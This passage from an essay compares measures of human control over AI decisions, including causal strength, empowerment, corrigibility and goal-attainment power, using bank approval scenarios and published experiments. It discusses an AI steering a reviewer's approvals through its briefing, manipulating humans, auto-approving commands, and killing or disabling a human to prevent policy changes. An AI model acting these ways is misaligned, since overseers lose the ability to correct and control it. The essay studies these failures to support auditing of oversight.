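But an older result in statistics shows that this doesn't help with informed agreement. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (*Quantifying causal influences*, 2012) asked how to measure the strength of a single arrow in a causal diagram, such as the one from H to O. They reject ordinary mutual information because a common cause can produce it between two variables with no arrow between them, as Cheryl's potassium deficiency does for her bananas and migraines.

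They also reject conditional mutual information because it is zero when one cause copies another. If H always equals W, H gives no information about O beyond what W gives, however strongly H affects O, which is why the competent reviewer scores 0.

Their own measure compares the system as it is with a version in which somebody has cut the arrow. The outcome still needs an input where her decision used to arrive, so it gets a random value with the same overall frequencies as her decisions. In their example, doctors redistribute a vaccine at random instead of giving it to the patients who ask for it, while keeping the total number of doses the same. In the loan office, the bank would shuffle the employee's decisions and apply each one to a file picked at random. The strength of the arrow is

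Σ P(h, w, o) log₂ [ P(o | h, w) / Σ P(h′) P(o | h′, w) ]

The inner sum runs over the possible shuffled decisions h′. Under informed agreement, her actual decision fixes the outcome, so the numerator is 1. After shuffling, each outcome has probability 1/2 whatever the file contains. The fraction is therefore 2 on every run, and the strength is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

| Case | ResQu score | Strength of the arrow from her choice to the loan outcome |
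|---|---|---|
| Working gate | 1 | 1 bit |
| Inert button | 0 | 0 |
| Steered approval | 0 | 1 bit |
| Standby override | 0 | 0.5 bits, or 0 if the model leaves out V |
| Trivial options | 0 | 0 |
| Informed agreement | 0 | 1 bit |

Janzing and colleagues prove that an arrow's strength equals the conditional mutual information plus a correction, which is 0 when the two causes are independent. H and W are independent at the working gate, so the conditional mutual information equals the arrow's full strength of 1 bit. Under informed agreement, the conditional mutual information is 0 and the correction is 1 bit.

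The correction also gives 1 bit to steered approval. This follows from a condition that Janzing and colleagues call locality, under which the strength of the arrow from H to O must not depend on how H came about. They want to measure the information flowing out of her decision, so what flowed into it is irrelevant. That suits their purpose, but a test of human control has to consider both what flowed into her decision and what flowed out. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of an arrow is not a share of the result, and that Janzing and colleagues never intended it to be one.

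The half bit for the standby override comes from the runs in which she agrees with the AI. In those runs V is off, and with V held off, shuffling her decision would change the outcome half the time. The degree of responsibility gave her too much credit because of the same flaw.

The measure also disagrees with the average causal effect about the bank whose software reverses a random half of the employee's decisions. The average effect is 0, and Janzing and colleagues count this type of case against using the average effect, because the model could not explain the outcomes without the arrow. The arrow's strength is 1 bit if the model includes the variable that determines which decisions the software reverses. But the employee can use that influence to control the outcomes only if she can see the variable, because she then knows on which loans to press the opposite button.

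Janzing and colleagues considered using channel capacity instead, which would measure how much a variable could affect the outcome rather than how much it did. They preferred to measure actual influence, partly because there are too few data on rare inputs for reliable estimates. In an approval system, however, the rare input is usually a refusal, and the bank employs the approver mainly so that she can refuse.

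## Empowerment: how far a person's actions could change the future

Channel capacity credits a person with options that she rarely uses, such as refusing a loan. For a channel with input X and output Y, it is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this quantity to an agent acting in the world. The agent's actions are the input, what it later senses is the output, and the rest of the world is the channel, whose capacity they called the agent's empowerment. Their original aim was to find a general motive for robots and simulated organisms that have no particular task. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no wine to open, because it adds to what they could do.

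In an approval system, the input is the employee's choice H, the output is the outcome O, and the AI is part of the channel. The probabilities of O come from interventions on H, as Salge and colleagues require, so a common cause of H and O cannot raise the score.

### Calculating the capacity

If the bank's software reverses 10% of the employee's decisions at random, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits when she approves and refuses equally often. This is also the capacity, because the reversals leave the same uncertainty whatever she chooses, and equal odds maximize the outcome's entropy. If the software reverses half of her decisions at random, the capacity is 0.

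If the software reverses every decision, the capacity is 1 bit again, because she can get either outcome by pressing the opposite button. This score is reasonable if she knows about the reversal, but if she doesn't, she gets the wrong outcome every time and still has the highest possible score.

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used to calculate how much the channel can carry, not to predict or recommend what the person does. Suppose the software carries out every approval but ignores half of the refusals. The capacity is about 0.32 bits, which the employee would reach only by refusing 40% of loans. Even an agent that tries to maximise its own empowerment moves to situations where the capacity is high rather than acting according to this distribution.

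The calculation is simpler in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. Entropy is greatest when all the possible results are equally likely, which makes empowerment

log₂ (number of distinguishable results)

Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that can stay where it is or step in one of four directions. Over five moves it has 3,125 possible action sequences, but on an open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Walls lower the figure. Sequences that lead to the same result count only once, so a bank can't raise an employee's empowerment by giving her eight buttons that all approve the loan.

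### Choices that change the score

Auditors who agree on this definition can still get different scores for the same office if they choose different horizons, meaning how far ahead they look. If a manager reinstates every refused loan within a week, the employee has 1 bit of empowerment over what happens today and none over what happens next month. A short horizon can also miss influence that takes time, such as a complaint that eventually changes the lending rules. The horizon should be long enough to include the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids picking a single date by drawing the future state from a random time, with nearer times more likely.

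Another choice is whether the person must fix her actions in advance (open-loop) or can respond to what she sees (closed-loop). Suppose the bank's software has two equally likely modes and stays in the same one all week. In one mode it carries out the employee's decisions, and in the other it reverses them, but she can't see which mode it is in. In the open-loop version, she fixes her choices for Monday and Tuesday beforehand and has no influence over Tuesday's outcome, so her empowerment over it is 0. In the closed-loop version, she sees Monday's outcome before choosing for Tuesday, which tells her the mode. She can then get whichever result she wants on Tuesday, so her empowerment over that outcome is 1 bit.

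In the same example, her empowerment depends on whether the auditor counts only the final state or the whole trajectory. Over both days' outcomes together, she has 1 bit of empowerment even if she fixes her choices in advance, because she can decide whether the two outcomes will match, although she can't decide what either will be.

Salge and colleagues use open-loop sequences because these are much easier to calculate. They expected closed-loop sequences to give similar results in most scenarios, but oversight is probably an exception, since a reviewer's job is to respond to what she sees.

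Once actions respond to outcomes, however, ordinary mutual information no longer measures influence. Suppose the employee's button does nothing, and on Tuesday she presses whichever button matches Monday's outcome. Her choices now carry information about the outcomes, but only because an outcome affected her. Directed information solves this by taking the steps in order. At each step, it counts only what her actions so far add to a prediction based on earlier outcomes:

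I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Here Aₜ is the action at step t, and Sₜ is the state that follows it. The inert button gives 0 bits on both days, while the software with two modes gives up to 1 bit, all of it on Tuesday. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues base their closed-loop version of empowerment on directed information.

The auditor must also choose between measuring the true state of the world and measuring what the person perceives. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's sensors, so their measure combines control with the ability to notice it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the true state instead, to capture an agent's actual influence. The true state is the better choice for a test of human control. With a measure based on perception, an employee who never hears what happened to the loans would score 0, even if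 each of her refusals stopped a loan. She would score 1 bit if the bank ignored her choice and followed the AI's proposal, as long as it always showed her a confirmation that matched the button she pressed.

Her empowerment still depends on what she knows when she acts. Suppose the software has a 50% chance of reversing her decision on each loan, independently of the others. Her empowerment is 0 if she can't tell which decisions it will reverse, and 1 bit on every loan if she can. Salge and colleagues cite a general result that knowing more about the situation never lowers average empowerment and can raise it.

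### The six cases

Ji and colleagues call the amount of information that a particular pattern of behaviour transmits effective empowerment, and the maximum over all patterns potential empowerment. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals at a working gate has a potential empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of about 0.19 bits.

The table gives potential empowerment in bits, first over the outcome O alone and then over a state that also includes the layout of the report. The last column gives effective empowerment over O once the AI's proposal W is known.

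| Case | Potential, over O | Potential, over O and the layout | Effective, over O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inert button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered approval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standby override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial options | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Informed agreement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Potential empowerment over O agrees with the average causal effect in all six cases. It gives the right result for the standby override, but it gives steered approval the highest possible score because the maximum includes patterns in which she ignores the briefing, even if she never would. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises channel capacity for leaving out bounded rationality, among other things.

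Effective empowerment gives steered approval a 0, but it also gives informed agreement a 0, which repeats the false alarm of the ResQu score.

The score of 3 bits for trivial options is correct for a state that includes the layout, but it has nothing to do with lending. Other additions to the state can also produce a positive score where a person seems to have no influence. If the state includes the bank's record of which button the employee pressed, even the inert button gives her 1 bit, because she controls the record. The standby override also gives 1 bit if the state includes whether it fired.

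Ji and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to count when they measured the empowerment of AI agents in Crafter, a survival game. They counted only the items an agent was carrying. If they had included its health and hunger, an agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that lowered its health. An auditor must also decide which outcomes matter before calculating the score, and a vendor should not be free to add outcomes afterwards.

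### Changing the AI's policy

People may want to correct the AI itself as well as veto its decisions one at a time. Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, adapts empowerment to measure how far they can. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. Policy-modification corrigibility is

max I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later time n)

given the current situation and the AI's current policy. The maximum is over all distributions of the policies that the human could think of. If a control panel lets a person keep the current AI policy or install one replacement, the score is 1 bit. With seven replacements to choose from, it is 3 bits. The six employees cannot change how the AI makes its proposals, so all of them score 0, including the one at the working gate.

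Turner wants the measure to give a score of 0 to an AI that kills or disables the human before she can change its policy. The score should be low if she has few options, although it may rise as she gets more time. An AI that merely copies her movements should get no credit, because its policy of copying stays the same. Manipulation should also lower the score, most of all when the AI gets her to install the same AI policy whichever policy she follows. Honest persuasion should not lower it, because she could presumably follow a policy of ignoring it.

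This could help with steered approval if the auditor treats the employee's whole policy, rather than her button press, as the input. Her capacity is still one bit if she could decide to check the file instead of trusting the briefing, and zero if no policy she could realistically follow avoids the briefing's influence. The competent reviewer has one bit in either case. But the auditor then has to find out which policies are realistic, and much of the criticism of Turner's post starts with that problem.

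*tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes a person locked in a box with a computer that gives her full control over the AI if she types the right password. If typing it is one of her available policies, the AI counts as highly corrigible, even though she may not know the password. An AI could also attach conditions that nobody would accept, such as entering a torture chamber before giving an instruction, or let people change only how it would behave in situations that will never arise.

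Another commenter supposes that there are 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad policies would then score about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for the good ones. The commenter suggests weighting changes by how much people care about them, and replacing the list of available policies with the expected effort of finding each one and switching to it. A further objection is that Turner's toy example, in which a human and an AI choose the colour of a room, builds manipulation into the rules of the game. In reality, somebody would have to define manipulation first, and an AI could exploit anything the definition left out.

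Turner replies that he meant to measure one aspect of corrigibility, not to propose a way to achieve it. The post calls the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". It also points out that an AI could get a high score by adopting the opposite of the policy the human asked for, or by killing her just before making the change she wanted. The password objection seems the most serious for an audit, since it applies to any measure that takes a maximum over things a person could do in principle. Testing which options real reviewers find would address much of this objection.

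### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

Researchers have also used empowerment to train AI systems, and it matters whose empowerment a system maximises. Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter to maximise their own empowerment, and the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but otherwise one came to dominate the other.

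An assistant can instead maximise the empowerment of the person it serves. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what she wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. The robot opens one of those two and the fourth door, because the others would not give her anywhere new to go.

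In Du and colleagues' first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. The person headed straight for a goal that the robot could not see. The experiment compared a robot that maximised the person's empowerment with robots that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, with 100 trials of each arrangement. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

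| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.30 steps) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.80 steps) |

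The robots that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the true goal, because the person then waited beside it indefinitely and gave them no further clues. Robots that maximised empowerment avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal. A robot that correctly guesses what someone wants can evidently help her more than one that keeps all her options open.

In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. An AI copilot could override the controls but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that received a bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time with one that did not. The bonus was only a rough substitute for channel capacity. Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and calculated the variance of the final positions,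 which measures how spread out the results are rather than how many the player can choose between.

The result is good evidence that the bonus made the game easier, but weaker evidence that it gave players more control. The person and the copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus depends on how controllable the craft is, whoever is controlling it. In a separate test with simulated pilots, a pilot that never touched the controls landed 9.7% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 5.9% with the ordinary one. That improvement can't have come from the pilot's influence, because the pilot had none. The human players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some of them commented that the craft was more stable but harder to steer left and right. When Du and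 colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants to maximise a person's effective empowerment. This objective sums the mutual information between the person's current action and a randomly chosen future state over time, with later steps counting for less. It uses the person's actual behaviour, so the assistant doesn't try to open up options she would never use.

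With two blocks on the grid, this method eventually did about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives average scores.

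| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment improved on AvE by a very large margin in the last kitchen, but the random assistant is the more informative comparison because it beat AvE in all three kitchens. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. The experiments included no real people, and the method assumes that the assistant can observe everything the person does.

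Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum on the average reward a person earns. The proof assumes that every pattern of rewards across the possible states is equally likely, which is a strong assumption because most such patterns would not resemble anything people want. The result also covers only one person, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that helping one user can disempower a bystander.

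### Language-model assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. The programmer's next piece of text cannot carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, so predictable text gives her little empowerment. The assistant may as well write that text for her and should stop when she reaches a real decision.

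The training method, called Empower, works as follows:

1. Take a program that somebody has already written, and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that came next.
3. Find the longest continuation whose negative log probability stays below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models using a method that needs no ratings or feedback from users. The training data was 4,138 programming questions, each with a solution written by a larger model, which also stood in for the programmer in later tests. The comparison assistants included untrained versions of the same models and versions trained to continue for a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text).

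On 554 new problems, the simulated programmer succeeded 17–18% of the time with Empower and 7–10% with the best alternative for each model. With a different language model as the programmer, the success rates were 22–28% with Empower and 17–20% with the best alternatives, and for one of the three assistants the difference was within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results show improvements close to that size for only one of the three assistants.

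The simulations also show why acceptance rates are a poor measure of help. In one comparison, the simulated programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and solved 16% of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 32% of suggestions but solved 28% of the problems. Short suggestions are easy to accept even when they don't lead to a working program.

Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, spending 15 minutes with each assistant.

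| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

All of these differences favoured Empower, although the difference in relevance was not statistically significant. The study supports the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but it doesn't show that Empower gave participants more influence over the finished program, because Ellis and colleagues did not measure participants' empowerment with either assistant.

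Text must be hard to predict to have much influence, but text that is hard to predict may still have little. It is hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result", but the program does the same thing either way. Leaving that choice to her, like letting the loan employee pick the layout of the report, gives a person little influence over the outcome.

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act automatically when the user would predictably take the same action. This would be dangerous for approvals. Suppose a model predicts a 97% chance that a reviewer will approve each command, independently of the others. At the 4-bit threshold used in the study with real people, the assistant could approve 91 commands in a row on her behalf. If she reviewed them herself, there is about a 94% chance that she would refuse at least one. A better model might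 predict which command she would refuse, so the assistant could stop there, but her control would then depend on the accuracy of that prediction.

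## The capability to reach goals, and its relation to empowerment

Suppose a woman has a remote control with eight unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different result. Her empowerment is 3 bits, the same as if the buttons were labelled, because channel capacity depends on what she could press. It does not depend on whether she knows what each button does or wants any of the results.

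Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring how many goals a person can reach, given what she knows and how well she chooses. They want AI systems to pursue this measure as an objective, but an auditor could also use it to score an existing arrangement. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they derive most of the formula from axioms.

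### From a goal to a probability

In this approach, a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the bank has refused a particular loan. The auditor lists goals that the person might have, but doesn't need to know which one she has.

The auditor also needs a human model, an account of how the person would act if she pursued each goal. The simplest model assumes that she always takes the action most likely to succeed. In a more realistic one, she sometimes follows habit, and otherwise usually picks a good action but not always the best one. She may also act on mistaken beliefs about what other people will do, but the score depends on what would actually happen.

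Her goal-attainment capability for a goal g in a state s, written C(s, g), follows from three rules:

- If s already satisfies g, C(s, g) = 1.
- If the process has ended without satisfying g, C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, g) C(s′, g).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, g) is the probability of each one if she pursues g. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes goals count for less if they take longer to reach.

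Suppose an employee wants to refuse a loan. The software carries out her refusal with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns the file to her the next day. She can try twice, and if both attempts fail, the bank grants the loan. With γ = 0.9, her capability before the second attempt is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Before the first attempt, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 0.85. Without discounting (γ = 1), it would be 0.96, the probability that she succeeds.

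Six axioms support this formula, but they also allow others. They require, for example, that a capability be 0 exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, and that it depend only on how the next state's capabilities are distributed. One alternative they allow is γ times the square root of the average squared capability. With little discounting, it would give a 50% chance of success a score of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes the discounted probability as a pragmatic choice of the simplest formula. The discounted probability is also by far the easiest to interpret.

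### From many probabilities to one score

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If the person can reach any one of k goals with certainty, her individual power is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much the score favours goals that she can reach reliably. Each part of the formula follows from particular axioms:

| Axioms | What they determine |
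|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter. The score rises continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one scores higher. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. | The score depends on a sum with one term for each goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score. | Each term rises faster and faster as the capability grows |
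| Discounting all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which situation scores higher. | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The scores for two independent situations add up. | The logarithm |

The axioms do not determine the discount factor, the list of goals, the human model or the exact value of ζ. Measuring in bits is a convention.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham called their use of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". Their later derivation of it has a gap. Suppose an employee decides on two unrelated loans, and each decision takes effect one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, her capability is 0.9 for granting the first loan and 0.9 for refusing the second. Her capability for doing both is also 0.9, because both happen at the same step, but the proof multiplies the two figures and gets 0.81. The scores are therefore not additive when there is discounting.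 The logarithm is still a sensible choice because it makes the result comparable with empowerment.

The axiom that favours reliable goals matters more for an audit. Suppose one person has two buttons, each guaranteed to produce a different result. Another has two buttons that each choose at random between two results, so she can get any one of four results with 50% probability. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of individual power. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit and the second has 0. This seems right, because the second person can't be sure of getting any result she wants.

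But the same preference can give the worse overseer a higher score. Suppose one employee can always get a loan granted but can get one refused only 20% of the time, while another succeeds 60% of the time at either. With ζ = 1, both score about 0.26 bits. With ζ = 2, the first scores 0.06 bits and the second −0.47, although the second would stop three times as many bad loans. This happens because the axiom treats all goals alike, while refusals matter more for oversight.

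*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recommends ζ = 2, partly because of a symmetry. Suppose there are k possible results and each is a goal. A person who can choose any of them has log₂ k bits. If the result is random whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. However, the paper requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy some goal on the list. The person then always has at least one capability of 1, so her score can never be negative and the symmetry disappears.

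We can treat the eight results of the woman's remote control as goals. If the buttons have labels, she can reach any of the eight, and her individual power is 3 bits. If they don't, she can only guess, so her capability to reach each goal is 1/8. Her individual power is then 0 bits with ζ = 1 and −3 bits with ζ = 2, but her empowerment is still 3 bits.

### People who make mistakes

With some human models, having more options can also lower a person's individual power. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, she gets what she wants 53% of the time, and with 100 options only 17%. Her individual power with ζ = 2 falls from 2.4 bits to 1.5, while her empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6. Her power with ζ = 2 is highest at 19 options, but with ζ = 1 more options would never lower it.

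Requests for confirmation have a similar optimum. Suppose a person wants an AI to do either A or B and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The AI acts if she confirms her order every time it asks, and otherwise she starts again. With γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the AI never asks for confirmation, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Empowerment gives no reason to ask, because it doesn't count her mistakes. The exact optimum depends on each press being equally likely to be wrong, which is doubtful for long sessions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered many prompts were less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

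A model of people's expectations that suits an AI's objective may not suit an audit. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the AI to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to reward the AI for making commitments, such as labelling its buttons, not for its realism. An auditor who used it would underestimate the power of anyone who trusts a reliable system.

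In their experiment, a locked door blocked a simulated person on a small grid. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know where she wanted to go learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that an AI can learn to help without guessing someone's goal. But maximising her empowerment would have given the robot the same reason to unlock the door, so the experiment doesn't favour one measure over the other.

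### How the measures bound each other

In simple cases, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. This holds when the person makes a single choice, never errs, and has every possible outcome as a goal, provided that ζ = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers longer interactions and people who make mistakes. They convert individual power into a smaller number, the floor, and show that

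floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and everything that happens afterwards. It measures how much an observer who didn't know her goal could learn about it by watching the results. Realised directed information is the information that her actual behaviour transmits to those results, whether or not that information relates to her goal.

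Suppose the employee again uses the software that carries out every approval but ignores half of the refusals, and she presses the wrong button on one loan in ten. Her two goals, a grant and a refusal, are equally likely. She succeeds 95% of the time when she wants a grant and 45% of the time when she wants a refusal, so with ζ = 1 and no discounting, her individual power is log₂ 1.4, or about 0.49 bits.

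| Quantity | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The least that the outcomes must reveal about her goal, given how often she succeeds | 0.12 |
| Goal revelation | How much the outcomes do reveal about her goal | 0.17 |
| Realised directed information | How much her actual button presses tell us about the outcomes | 0.31 |
| Empowerment | The most that any pattern of button presses could transmit | 0.32 |

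Goal revelation is lower than directed information because she makes mistakes. A mistaken press can change the outcome, so it transmits information, but not about her goal. If she always acted the same way for a given goal, the two quantities would be equal.

The proof has four steps. Let N be the number of goals, all equally likely, and assume that no result satisfies more than one.

1. An observer sees the result and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it satisfies. The guess is correct whenever she succeeds, so the chance of a correct guess is at least her average capability. That average is at least 2^I / N, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more never increases it.
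2. The observer is therefore wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2^I / N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess this accurate. Subtracting that limit from the initial log₂ N bits gives the floor, log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the guarantee is no better than random guessing, the floor is 0.
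3. The person's goal can affect the results only through her actions. The results therefore can't reveal more about her goal than the total information that her actions transmit.
4. Empowerment is the maximum that any pattern of behaviour could transmit, and her actual behaviour is one such pattern.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. This gives little reason to doubt the inequalities, because the proof is short and uses standard results.

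The floor rises with individual power and equals log₂ N when the person can reach every goal with certainty. High individual power therefore guarantees high goal revelation and high empowerment, but neither guarantees high individual power.

Goal revelation can also be low for the harmless reason that many goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred different goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the results can reveal at most 1 bit about which goal a person has. For example, an employee might have a hundred reasons for refusing a loan, but she would press the same button for all of them.

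### Many futures and no useful ones

People usually care about coarse features of the world, such as whether a room is clean, and not about where each particle of dust ends up. Empowerment, however, counts every distinguishable arrangement of the dust. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this objection with an example in which the setup with higher empowerment is useless.

A person stands in a hub connected to four rooms, and her goal is to enter a particular one. There is also a board of seven switches that do nothing she cares about. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either let the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

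If the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results, since she can flip any one of the seven switches or leave the board unchanged. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible histories, which is 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't enter any room. If the robot opens the rooms, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or enter none. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

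| The robot's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore block the rooms. The difference can be arbitrarily large, because adding switches increases empowerment without giving her access to anything. She could flip switches to tell an observer which room she wants, but she still wouldn't get in.

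A defender of empowerment could reply that the auditor should measure only which room she enters, not the board. Her empowerment would then be 0 with the rooms blocked. This works, but choosing which outcomes count is very close to listing goals. The example is a strong objection to maximising influence over everything, but a weaker one to measuring empowerment over a well-chosen outcome, such as whether the bank grants the loan.

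### The right information and the wrong result

Choosing outcomes carefully doesn't help with a scrambled interface. Suppose a person has two possible goals, A and B. With a working interface, she reaches her goal 90% of the time and otherwise sees the same error whichever goal she had. Somebody then swaps the connections, so that trying for either goal produces the other one or an error.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal | Floor |
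|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

The observer learns her goal completely on 90% of runs and learns nothing on the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits. With the swapped interface, the observer can still work out what she wanted, because she always wanted the opposite of what she got. With any number of goals, if an interface consistently delivers the result of pursuing a different goal, the results reveal just as much, but she never gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that earlier research on assistive interfaces found the same problem, since shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state.

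Empowerment has this weakness too, since an employee whose decisions the software always reverses gets the same score whether or not she knows about the reversal. Her individual power differs between the two cases. If she knows, she presses the opposite button and has a capability of 1 for either outcome. If she doesn't know, both capabilities are 0.

A real person would often soon notice a swap this consistent and adapt to it. This is a reason to include learning in the human model, which the capability formula allows. But someone who uses the interface only once, or never finds out what happened afterwards, has no chance to learn.

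### Random environments

These counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person chose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Any of the outcomes could be her goal, and she always took the action most likely to produce it.

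The inequalities held in every state. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274. In 57.8% of environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. The state with the highest floor also had the highest goal revelation in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power, so ranking the states by individual power would give the same result.

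The paper compares these rates to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, they usually still favoured similar states. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, agreement across the whole ranking was lower with more actions and outcomes, and real systems have far more of both.

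The simulation also favoured agreement between empowerment and individual power, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, because it included no irrelevant switches or scrambled interfaces. It supports using empowerment as a rough substitute for individual power when every outcome matters and people understand their options, but an auditor often can't assume either condition.

### The six cases

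The obvious goals for the six approval systems are a grant (O = 1) and a refusal (O = 0). The table uses no discounting and gives individual power for ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, and for ζ = 2. Only ζ = 2 satisfies the axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which require ζ > 1.

| Case | Capability for a grant | Capability for a refusal | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
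|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working gate | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Inert button | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 bit |
| Steered approval, human model without steering | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
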